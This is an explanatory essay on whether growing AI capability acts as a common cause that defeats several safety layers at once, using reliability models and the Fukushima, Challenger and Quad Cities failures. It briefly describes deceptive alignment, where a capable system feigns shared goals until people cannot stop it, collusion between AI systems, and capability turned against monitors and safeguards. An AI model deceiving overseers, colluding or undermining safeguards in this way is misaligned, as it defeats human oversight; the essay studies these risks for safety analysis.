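# How AI capability growth differs from physical stress as a common cause of safeguard failure

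## Redundant protections, common causes and the claim about AI capability

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more protections from one shared cause. The term comes from safety engineering, where designers guard against a serious accident with several protections, any one of which should be enough if the others fail. A flood, a fire or extreme cold can defeat all of them together, so a plant may have much less protection than the number of its safety systems suggests. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also use several protections, and they worry that capability could be a common cause of failure. Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone draws out its full performance, whether or not it does those things in ordinary use.

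The comparison matters in practice because engineers' methods for estimating how much a shared cause weakens a set of protections rely on assumptions about the kind of cause involved. Those assumptions hold fairly well for a flood but may not hold for growing AI capability.

### Why redundancy works

Suppose a protection fails one time in ten. If a second, equally unreliable protection is placed behind it, harm gets through only when both fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of the other, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Adding a third independent protection with the same failure rate lowers the probability that all three fail to 0.001.

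*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. The single technique leaves a 0.01 risk of harm. The ten together leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent and that harm requires all ten to fail. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, and the developer would be better off with the single technique.

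The rule that covers all these cases is

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

An engineer can replace the last term with the plain probability that B fails only if the two failures are independent. When the protections share a weakness, A's failure is a sign that conditions are bad for B too, so multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

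Building safety from several imperfect protections is called defence in depth. A common picture of it is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In AI work, a slice, or layer, may be an output filter, a human review, or a monitor, which is an AI system or classifier that reads another system's outputs, reasoning or actions and flags the dangerous ones. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

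### Causes and couplings

Nuclear engineers call the cases in which the multiplication gives the wrong answer common-cause failures. *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines them as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". A root cause is a basic reason for the failure, and correcting it would stop the failure from happening again. It differs from the proximate cause, which is the condition an inspector finds first and may be only a symptom.

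The agency's example is a pump that fails because moisture has got into its control cabinet. The humidity is the proximate cause. It results from a trigger event, such as a steam leak in the pump room, and a conditioning event, in which a maintenance crew failed to seal the cabinet properly and so had already left the pump vulnerable. The root cause is carelessness in maintenance or a gap in the written procedure. For two pumps to fail this way, both cabinets must be badly sealed and the same steam must be able to reach both.

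A coupling factor is a characteristic that makes a group of components susceptible to the same failure mechanism. Examples include similar design, a shared location, a shared environment and shared maintenance or testing procedures. Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components by the same kinds of similarity. Engineers can defend against the cause of failure by hardening each component, for instance by checking the seals, or against the coupling by making the components or their surroundings less alike. Decoupling leaves each component as likely to fail as before but makes the components less likely to fail together.

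### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The 2011 flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan shows how many ways a single cause can defeat safeguards. At 14:46 on 11 March, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the site had thirteen emergency diesel generators for its six reactor units, two for each unit and a third for Unit 6. One of Unit 4's generators was out of service for maintenance. The other twelve started automatically, as designed.

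About fifty minutes later, a tsunami with a run-up height of 14 to 15 metres overwhelmed seawalls built for 5.5 metres. Eleven of the twelve generators were soon supplying no power, and Units 1 to 5 had no alternating current. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), inferred a single cause from the timing. TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami* notes that the emergency power survived the main shock, then failed across the site within a limited interval, and that instruments recorded no aftershock at that moment. Equipment further along the water's path into the buildings also tended to fail later.

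The flood could disable a generator without touching it. Many of the generators stood in turbine-building basements with most of their switchgear, where the water could reach either directly. But most of the site's generators also needed seawater for cooling, and the pumps that supplied it stood in the open on the shore. TEPCO considers it highly probable that a flooded cooling pump for one of Unit 2's generators tripped, and that protective logic shut the generator down about a minute later. Both of Unit 5's generators also stopped, although the company found no flood marks on either.

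Three generators were air-cooled, so they did not depend on the pumps. Two of them, belonging to Units 2 and 4, were on the ground floor of a separate building and appear to have stayed dry, but the flood ruined their switchgear in the basement. The third, at Unit 6, was in its own building on higher ground, where it escaped the flood and kept running.

In the terms of the 1992 guidance, the tsunami was a trigger event, and the low placement of the equipment, which had existed for decades, was a conditioning event. The IAEA advises analysts to model known dependencies explicitly, such as a generator's need for a cooling pump, and to reserve the term "common-cause failure" for dependencies not modeled this way. The comparison with AI requires a wider sense of the term, which includes every generator the tsunami disabled, regardless of how the damage occurred.

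### The beta-factor model

For the undrawn dependencies analysts need a number. The beta factor, written β, is the simplest: the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which takes out its partners as well. If each of two components fails with total probability Q, the shared part of that is βQ and the separate part is (1 − β)Q. Both components fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail separately:

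P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If two layers each fail with probability 0.1, and a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each layer also fails separately with probability 0.09, so the probability that both fail separately is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. The total probability that both layers fail is about 0.0181, nearly double the 0.01 for independent layers. (This sum double-counts the rare cases in which shared and separate failures coincide, an error of less than half a per cent.)

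The effect grows as layers accumulate, because the shared part does not shrink.

| Number of layers, each failing with probability 0.1 | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | All fail, if every failure is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.1 |

When a tenth of the failures are shared, going from two layers to ten reduces the risk from 0.0181 to about 0.01, and adding more layers cannot reduce it below 0.01. At that point, an engineer gains more by decoupling the layers than by adding another.

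The IAEA offers a β of 0.1 as a "presumably conservative" value for a first screening of a plant, before any detailed analysis. The beta factor is cruder than the models the agency recommends for a full study, because it leaves out shared causes that disable only two components out of three. The more general treatment gives each combination of failures its own probability. In a group of three similar components, the total failure probability of any one of them is then Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃, where Q₁ is the probability that it fails alone, Q₂ that it fails with one particular partner, and Q₃ that all three fail together.

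All these numbers come from records of past failures. Because multiple failures are rare, the agency considers it highly unlikely that a single plant will have enough of them for good statistics, so analysts pool events from many plants and judge how each would have played out in their own. The resulting estimates can be too high or too low, and the NRC report warns that some of its modelling uncertainties could lead to overestimates. For the comparison with AI, a more important limitation is that β does not represent how strong the shared cause was, who or what determined its strength, or whether it might change in response to the protections. Shock models, another class, do represent the stress itself. A beta factor holds for the future only if causes continue to occur much as they did before.

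### The three legs of an AI safety case

The safety case is another tool that AI developers have borrowed from nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It needs an objective, arguments that the developer has met it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the arguments hold. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths.

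The arguments are of three kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm even if it tried. In a safeguard argument, the developer claims that protections would stop the harm, and in a propensity argument, that the system would not try. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on inability, which they thought suited the systems of 2024, and add the other two for systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. A developer turns to these other arguments largely because the inability argument is weakening, so the three are not redundant in quite the way that generators are. Multiplying three small failure probabilities, one for each argument, would count on all three holding at the same time, which may never happen.

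Rising capability affects each leg differently. A flood causes a generator to fail, and an engineer can prevent this by moving the generator uphill. A developer cannot protect the inability leg in this way, because the leg is the claim that the system's capability lies below some line, so capability above that line is itself the failure rather than a cause of it. The developer can only measure capability carefully and leave a margin. In the sketch, the case holds within a stated buffer for later improvements, and the developer must write a new case when the buffer is gone. The safeguard leg is more like the generator, because a more capable system may cause safeguards to fail by producing work that a human reviewer cannot judge or an output that a filter misses. Some layers will be affected more than others. On the propensity leg, greater capability does not in itself make a system inclined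 to do harm, but it can weaken the evidence that the system has no such inclination. Dung and Mai describe the hypothesis of deceptive alignment, on which sufficiently capable systems may pretend to share human goals until people can no longer stop them. If that is a real possibility, a record of good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for a strong system than for a weak one.

A single beta factor spread over the three legs would thus lump together a contradiction, a cause and a loss of evidence.

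### Seven techniques against seven failure modes

Determining whether capability is a shared cause of failure requires examining each safety technique. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to which AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions, so they conducted one. They assessed seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes. Alignment techniques are methods of training or design meant to make an AI system behave as people intend. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

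One of the seven failure modes is "extreme or discontinuous" capability development, which defeats five of the seven techniques. The others are safety burdens that developers will not accept, deceptive alignment that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more broadly), tasks whose results are no easier to evaluate than to produce, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training to new situations.

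| Technique | How it works | Effect of capability growth, according to Dung and Mai |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards what they rate well | Fails at high capability, when raters cannot judge work far beyond their own skill |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI evaluator does the rating by written principles | May fail after a jump, which could leave the evaluator much weaker than the system in training |
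| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | May fail after a jump, when one generation is too weak to guide the next |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Plausibly fails at a level where the judge can no longer follow |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | May fail at high capability, if goals emerge anyway or if answers alone can manipulate people |
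| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Likely holds at any level |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and training combines the results into a stronger one | Holds, because the person's part in the process governs which skills the system learns |

The count of five follows the text of the paper, where Dung and Mai conclude that capability development is a failure mode for Scientist AI. In their summary table they mark this as unclear, which would make the count four. The table and text also differ on iterated amplification, which they list as not prone to deception or collusion in the table but say may be prone to both in the text.

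Five of the seven techniques fall under the heading of capability, but that heading covers two conditions, which weakens the case for capability as a common cause. Human feedback, debate and Scientist AI are at risk when capability is very high, however slowly it got there. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are at risk when capability rises in large jumps, but might still work if it rises a long way in small steps. A slow rise and a sudden one would therefore defeat different sets of techniques, and a developer has some control over which happens.

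The two exceptions are also less reassuring than they look. Iterated amplification is an exception partly because it limits capability. Dung and Mai expect that splitting tasks will at some point become too complex for a human mind, which restricts how capable the system can be and gives developers a reason to choose something else. On their account, representation engineering still fails if deceptive alignment appears early enough, and deceptive alignment is a hypothesis about sufficiently capable systems. The table's columns are not separate causes, so capability may also contribute to failures listed under other columns.

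Dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven techniques, is a more widely shared weakness than capability. The three techniques that developers can most easily adopt, the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share almost all their failure modes, which Dung and Mai trace to their common training pipeline. A nuclear engineer would recognise this as similarity of design, an ordinary coupling factor that would exist even if capability stopped growing.

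Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical. They ran no experiment and estimated no failure rates, and they call their work "highly exploratory and uncertain". Two techniques share a failure mode if both can fail under the same condition, but turning this into a probability requires a value for β, which the analysis does not provide. Dung and Mai also considered only training and design, not monitoring, so their results bear mostly on the propensity leg. The claim that capability can defeat every leg of a safety case at once goes well beyond what they tried to show.

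### Three differences from a flood

Dung and Mai argue that because capability development threatens most of the techniques, political means of shaping the course of AI development could be enormously valuable. The same conclusion would make no sense for a tsunami like the one at Fukushima, and the reason is the first of three differences between capability and a physical stress. Developers choose how much capability to build and release, while the operators of a coastal plant can choose the seawall but not the wave. Second, an AI system, or a person using one, can direct capability against the safeguards themselves, while a flood isn't directed at anything. Third, greater capability strengthens some of the defences, for example when a better model serves as the monitor, but a flood doesn't make a backup generator more reliable. Each difference might require only new numbers in the engineers'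 model, or a new variable, arrow or decision in its structure, or might make it impossible to get a usable probability from the model.

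## How engineers model a shared stress, and what would break the model

To examine these differences, an analyst needs a shock model, which, unlike the beta factor, represents the stress itself. In this model, an external shock occurs with a given frequency and causes the common failures (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014, *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*).

### The binomial failure rate model

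The reliability analyst William Vesely proposed a shock model in 1977 that engineers call the binomial failure rate model. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, worked out how to fit it to data. The model describes a group of m identical layers. Each layer fails on its own at a constant rate λ. Separately, shocks hit the whole group at random moments, at a constant average rate μ. When a shock hits, each layer fails with probability p, independently of the others.

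The number of layers that fail in a shock therefore follows the binomial distribution, which gives the model its name:

P(exactly k of m layers fail, given a shock) = C(m, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k layers out of m. The chance that a shock defeats every layer is pᵐ, so such shocks occur at a rate of μpᵐ.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, work through a case with three redundant channels, any one of which is enough to keep the system safe. Shocks arrive about once in 100,000 hours, or roughly every eleven years, and each channel has a 0.2 chance of failing in a shock. All three then fail in 0.2³ = 0.008 of shocks, or one in 125. Each channel also fails on its own five times in a million hours, and nobody notices a failure until the yearly test. The average probability that all three channels are down when the system needs them is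 about 0.00037. Shocks contribute 0.00035 of this, or about 94%, and coincidences between separate failures contribute the other 0.00002. But shocks cause two in seven of any one channel's failures, so an engineer who studied the channels one at a time would see shocks as the smaller problem.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe the shock rate as the degree of stress and p as the resistance built into the equipment. Because the two are separate, an engineer can ask what happens if shocks become more frequent while the equipment stays the same, or if the equipment improves while the shock rate stays the same.

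The basic model was too optimistic about large groups. According to Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, Atwood found that it underestimated the probability that all the layers fail. With p at 0.2, every extra layer cuts pᵐ to a fifth, so ten layers would almost never fail together. Atwood therefore added a second kind of shock, the lethal shock, which arrives at its own constant rate ω and causes every layer to fail. The rate at which all m layers fail in a shock is then

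μpᵐ + ω

Adding layers shrinks the first term but does not change the second. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives an example of how much a term like ω can matter. Fifteen components in parallel, each with a 0.2 chance of failing, would all fail with a probability of about three in a hundred billion if they were independent. If they share a power supply that fails with a probability of one in 100,000, the system's failure probability is at least one in 100,000, however many components the engineer adds.

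The shock rate is hard to estimate because many shocks do no visible damage. Rausand and Lundteigen note that an analyst would need a record of every shock, including those that caused no channel to fail. Even a recorded failure can be ambiguous. Atwood asks whether "dirt in valve" describes an isolated fault or a shared shock that happened to disable only one valve. He also cites a report on 96 reactor control rods that failed to insert fully. The suggested cause was oil leaking past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe that so many seals had leaked by coincidence and assumed an unrecognised common cause, but that left him unsure how to classify a report of a single leaking seal.

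Kelly and Hemphill tested the estimation methods on simulated records as sparse as real ones. The binomial failure rate estimators did best when the probability of common-cause failure was very small, but their estimates could be too low when the simulated failures did not follow the model. The beta factor method gave estimates that were too high, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. In many runs, the only joint failures on record involved exactly two units. The usual method then gives p = 0, which would mean that shocks never cause failures, even though the record contains some that did.

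### Two levels of stress

A shock is brief, but heat, humidity and vibration can make failures more likely for as long as they last. Rausand and Lundteigen treat this increased stress as a separate category of common cause. An analyst can model both shocks and increased stress by listing the conditions a system may face and estimating how likely each layer is to fail under each one.

Suppose two layers, A and B, operate in normal conditions 90% of the time and under stress 10% of the time. Each fails with probability 0.02 in normal conditions and 0.5 under stress. In either condition, one layer's failure does not change the chance that the other fails.

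| Conditions | Share of the time | Each layer fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Stress | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Average over both | | 0.068 | 0.02536 |

An engineer who knew only that each layer fails 6.8% of the time, and assumed the failures were independent, would estimate the chance of both failing together as 0.068 × 0.068, or 0.46%. The true figure is 2.54%, about five and a half times as high. Nearly 99% of the joint failures occur during the tenth of the time when the system is stressed.

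In this example, the layers' failures are correlated even though neither layer affects the other, because A's failure is evidence that the system is under stress. Before anything fails, the chance that the system is under stress is 10%. Once A has failed, that chance rises to 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74%, and the chance that B fails rises from 6.8% to about 37%.

The error grows with the number of layers. Three such layers would all fail 0.03% of the time if they were independent, but the true figure is 1.25%, about forty times as high. Each further layer still helps, because it halves the chance that all of them fail under stress, but the engineer would expect a much larger improvement from a layer that fails 6.8% of the time.

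### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Call each set of conditions a situation, x, and let P(x) be its probability. The situation profile is the full list of these probabilities, or more exactly the probability distribution over the situations or attacks that the layers will meet. Let a(x) be the probability that A fails in situation x, and b(x) the probability that B does. If the failures are independent within each situation, both layers fail there with probability a(x) × b(x), and the overall probability is the average of this product over the profile:

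P(A and B both fail) = Σ P(x) × a(x) × b(x)

The average failure probabilities of the two layers are Q_A = Σ P(x) × a(x) and Q_B = Σ P(x) × b(x). By definition, the covariance of a and b is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives the formula:

P(A and B both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(a, b)

An engineer who assumes independence calculates only the first term, and the covariance term corrects the result. The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and zero when the two difficulties are uncorrelated. In the two-level example it is 0.02536 − 0.00462 = 0.02074, more than four times the first term. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that in some experiments with redundant software the covariance "dwarfed the product".

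*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs that different teams write to the same specification, in the hope that the programs will not share errors. Some inputs are harder to program for than others, so if one team makes a mistake, another is more likely to make one too, even if the teams never speak. Eckhardt and Lee proved that such programs fail independently only if every input that can come up is equally likely to cause a failure. R. P. Hughes separately reached a similar result for hardware in 1987. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates Hughes's model with two identical emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, that is evidence that conditions are hard on both.

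For two layers of the same type, a(x) and b(x) are the same function. The covariance is then a variance, which cannot be negative, so identical layers cannot do better than independent ones. How much worse they do depends on how much their chance of failing varies between environments. Littlewood compares two extremes in which a pump fails a tenth of the time on average. If its chance of failing is 0.1 in every environment, two pumps both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails elsewhere, two pumps both fail with probability 0.1, so the second pump adds no protection. Records of single pumps would look the same in both cases.

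Layers of different types can fail together less often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and Littlewood later did the same for Hughes's model of hardware. Each type has its own pattern of hard situations, so the covariance can be negative. Littlewood and Strigini suggest choosing hardware so that each unit is most reliable in a different temperature range. Suppose that unit A fails 10% of the time in the cold and 1% in the heat, that unit B does the reverse, and that cold and heat are equally common. Each unit fails 5.5% of the time overall, so independence would predict a joint failure probability of 0.3%. The true figure is 0.1%, because B is more reliable in the conditions where A is less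 reliable.

When there are only two levels, and the system is under stress for a fraction s of the time, the covariance reduces to a short expression:

cov(a, b) = s × (1 − s) × (rise in A's failure probability under stress) × (rise in B's failure probability under stress)

In the earlier example, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.02074, as before. It is positive if both layers get worse under stress and negative if one gets worse while the other gets better, as might happen when greater capability strengthens a monitor.

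### Screening off

The derivation depends on independence within each situation, and philosophers have a name for this. A common cause screens off joint failure if, once its level is known, the failure of one layer says nothing about the failure of another. The idea comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* traces the formal version to his work of 1956. Reichenbach proposed that if two simultaneous events, A and B, occur together more often than chance would predict, they have an earlier common cause C that meets four conditions:

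- A is more likely when C occurs than when it does not.
- B is more likely when C occurs than when it does not.
- When C occurs, A and B are independent.
- When C does not occur, A and B are independent.

The last two are the screening-off conditions. In the two-level example, C is the stress, and all four conditions hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these conditions guarantee that A and B are correlated. This is because every factor in the expression for their covariance is positive. Philosophers have argued that Reichenbach's principle needs to be modified if it is to cover all correlations. Engineers need only the narrower claim that the stress in their model screens off the failures of their layers from one another.

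That claim can fail if the analyst describes the stress too coarsely. Suppose that half of the stressed periods are mild, with each layer failing with probability 0.1, and half are severe, with each failing with probability 0.9. Each layer still fails with an average probability of 0.5 under stress and 6.8% of the time overall. But the probability that both fail under stress is now (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 instead of 0.25, and the overall probability that both fail rises from 2.5% to 4.1%. The failures are no longer independent given that the system is under stress, because A's failure is a sign that the stress is severe. Lethal shocks raise the same problem, since an analyst who knows only that some shock has occurred, and sees one layer fail, has reason to suspect a lethal one.

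The remedy is to divide the situations more finely. Littlewood and Strigini, who apply the formula to software that detects intruders in computer networks, recommend grouping attacks by type and by conditions, such as heavy or light network traffic. The analyst then applies the formula within each group. If at least one detector is about equally likely to miss every attack in a group, the covariance for that group is negligible and the analyst can multiply the two averages.

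Finer divisions do not help when one failure directly causes another. If one pump fails and a second then breaks under the extra load, the first failure raises the chance of the second, however precisely the analyst knows the weather. Many engineers call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from common-cause failure.

### Four assumptions about the stress

An analyst who uses these models for a flood or a heatwave normally relies on four assumptions:

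1. The frequency of the stress does not depend on the protections.
2. The stress does not select situations in which several layers are weak.
3. More of the stress weakens every layer.
4. Past data describe future stress.

The first assumption is part of the binomial failure rate model, in which the shock rate μ is constant. Adding a layer changes m, and hardening the layers changes p, but neither changes μ. A seawall does reduce how often water reaches a plant's generators, and an engineer can account for this with a lower μ, but building the wall does not make the waves higher.

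The second is also part of that model. Shocks arrive at random moments at a constant rate, so they are no more likely on a day when two layers are weak, and p is the same for every shock. The covariance formula, by contrast, holds for any situation profile. If both layers are weak in most situations, the formula gives a high joint failure probability. The mistake is to measure the covariance under one profile and rely on it under another. Littlewood and Strigini warn of this when they note that attackers control the mix of attacks a system will meet.

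The binomial failure rate model includes the third assumption because its shocks can only add failures. A layer's total failure rate is λ + pμ, which rises with μ for every layer if p is above zero. The covariance formula does not need this assumption, and physical stresses do not always satisfy it. For example, heavy rain may flood a pump room while keeping an emergency reservoir full.

Only the usual applications of the model make the fourth assumption. The model holds μ and p constant over the period under study, but the analyst chooses their values, usually from records. The uncertainty ranges in Atwood (1987), *Distributions for Binomial Failure Rate Parameters*, for instance, rest on event reports filed by US nuclear operators. An analyst who expected worse storms could reject those values, enter a higher μ and keep the model. Eckhardt and Lee build a form of the assumption into their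 mathematics by drawing each input independently from the same unchanging distribution. This makes the future resemble the past, but measurements of the past could still be wrong.

A cause that violates the first three assumptions is therefore a problem for the binomial failure rate model itself, whereas the covariance formula can still hold when all four are violated. The formula requires only that the layers fail independently of one another in any given situation, and that the analyst uses the profile of situations the layers will actually face. The second may be the harder requirement to meet, because the analyst has to find that profile.

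### Three verdicts

When a new kind of cause does not fit a model, the analyst may have to do anything from adjusting the model slightly to abandoning it. The smallest adjustment is a parameter change, which replaces only the model's numbers. For example, if a warming climate raised the share of time under stress in the two-level example from 10% to 20%, the analyst would change that one input and repeat the same calculation. The probability that both layers fail would rise from 2.5% to 5.0%.

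A structural change means the model needs a new variable, a new arrow between variables, or a decision. Suppose a ship has one engine, which fails on 2% of voyages in calm weather and 50% of voyages in storms. The captain meets storms on 10% of voyages, so the ship loses power on 6.8% of them. The owner fits a second engine of the same kind, expecting power losses to fall to 2.5% of voyages. But the captain feels safer, sails in worse weather, and meets storms on 30% of voyages. Both engines then fail on 7.5% of voyages, so the ship loses power more often than it did with one engine. To predict this, the model needs the captain's decision and an arrow to it from the number of engines.

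Whether the model needs the arrow can depend on the question. An analyst who wants to know only how often the ship loses power as the captain now sails it can enter 30% for storms and leave the model's structure unchanged. An owner deciding whether to buy the engine needs the arrow, because the purchase will change that percentage.

The third verdict, breakdown, means the model gives no usable probability. Suppose an engineer must estimate the probability that two pumps both fail in a kind of chemical fire that has never happened. The manufacturer has tested the pumps only up to 50 °C, and nobody knows how often such fires will occur or how hot they will burn. The covariance formula still holds, but the engineer has no basis for estimating the situation profile or either pump's failure probability. The joint probability could lie anywhere between zero and the failure probability of the more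 reliable pump, which is also unknown.

Scarce data alone do not break the model. When Kelly and Hemphill's sparse records produced a p of zero, an analyst could still get a rough figure by pooling more records or starting from a prior estimate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even educated guesses are useful in a probability model, because some comparisons between designs hold over a wide range of inputs. The engineer with the two pumps cannot say how likely they are to fail together, but can still tell that the second pump is safer out of the fire's reach than beside the first.

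## Capability is chosen by developers

A stress is exogenous if it comes from outside the modelled system, as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi did, and endogenous if something inside the system determines it. Capability is endogenous because a developer decides how much computing power to train a model with, what to train it for and who may use it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to show that a company can do so responsibly. Amodei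 could have that motive and still be right, and the narrower claim that developers set the capability of their own models is hard to dispute. But this may not distinguish AI from physical systems, because people sometimes choose physical stresses too.

### Challenger and the cold

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking through the joint, with the second as a backup for the first.

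When a booster ignites, the pressure inside it bends the joint, and the gap the O-rings must fill widens for about 0.6 seconds. A squeezed O-ring must spring back quickly enough to follow the widening gap, or the gas must push it into place. An O-ring at 75°F (24°C) responds five times as fast as one at 30°F (−1°C). The air at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the failed joint was probably near 28°F (−2°C).

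The cold stiffened both the primary and secondary O-rings, and tests after the accident showed that ice in the joint could prevent the secondary from sealing. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, was also concerned that a cold primary might take so long to fail that the gap would already be too wide for the secondary to seal. Bench tests suggested that the secondary could be relied on only for about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Stiffness and ice are common causes, but Boisjoly's mechanism is a cascade, in which the primary's slow failure contributes to the secondary's. The two failures are therefore not fully independent even at a given temperature.

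NASA chose to launch in cold weather that it could not control. On the evening before the launch, with 26°F forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not flying below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature of any previous flight. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion of about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, both testified that the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, a reversal of the usual burden of proof. They could not, because nobody had flown at that temperature. Even after the launch, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the six joints had held.

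The commission also found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' recommendation. An organisation can therefore choose a stress that its decision-makers do not understand.

### Quad Cities and the steam dryers

The stress at the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois was more fully a choice. Its owner, Exelon, asked the NRC for permission to raise the thermal power of each of the plant's two reactors from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts. Such an increase, called a power uprate, produces more electricity from the same reactor but also sends steam through the plant faster.

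Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. In June, according to the NRC (2004), a cover plate broke off its steam dryer, which sits above the core and removes moisture from the steam. Pieces of the plate travelled down the main steam line. Exelon fitted thicker plates with stronger welds. A year later, the dryer had cracks about 90 inches (2.3 metres) long. In autumn 2003, Unit 1's dryer lost a 6.5-by-9-inch piece of metal that an extensive search failed to find. The NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon* describes further cracking in Unit 2's dryer in March 2004, after about eight more months at the higher power.

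Exelon blamed vibration from the faster steam. Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* reports that the flow caused an unexpected acoustic resonance, and that Exelon eventually replaced both dryers. Repeated failures on two units soon after the uprate make the connection hard to doubt at Quad Cities, although John Hosler, an industry researcher quoted in the same article, says dryer problems are not always connected with uprates.

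The dryer is not a safety system, and the NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. But the vibration in Unit 1 also damaged a relief valve and the supports of the main steam lines. The NRC warned that a plant running at higher power might rely more on equipment such as relief valves. Raising the power could therefore weaken some protections while increasing the need for them.

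Exelon knew the new power level in advance but did not know how it would affect the dryers. The company had used an NRC-approved method that three other plants had used for their uprates. John Sieber, a member of an NRC advisory committee that had agreed to the increase, recalled in 2004 that the committee had worried about faster flow mainly because of corrosion, not vibration and cracking. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004) quotes Exelon's finding that the root cause was the industry's lack of experience with such failures.

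Choice distinguishes AI capability from floods but not from all physical stresses, since operators also choose a reactor's power. Exelon created the stress for commercial benefit and could reduce it by turning the power down. NASA had less control because it could only wait for a warmer day, and TEPCO could not even postpone the wave. An AI developer is closest to Exelon, but Exelon could measure its reactor's power directly, while a developer has to infer capability from tests.

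### The stress frequency becomes a policy

Developers partly decide the share of time that safeguards spend under stress from AI capability, whereas analysts estimate that share for floods. In the earlier example, each of two layers failed with probability 0.02 in normal conditions and 0.5 under stress. For AI, "normal" can stand for models below some level of capability and "stressed" for models above it. These illustrative numbers show how much the chance of both layers failing depends on the developer's policy.

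| Share of time at the stressed level | Each layer fails | Both fail, assuming independence | Both actually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.46% | 2.54% |
| 50% | 26% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 45.2% | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If a developer chooses never to operate at the stressed level, the same two layers both fail with a probability of 0.04%. If the developer operates there 90% of the time, the probability is 22.5%, more than 500 times as high.

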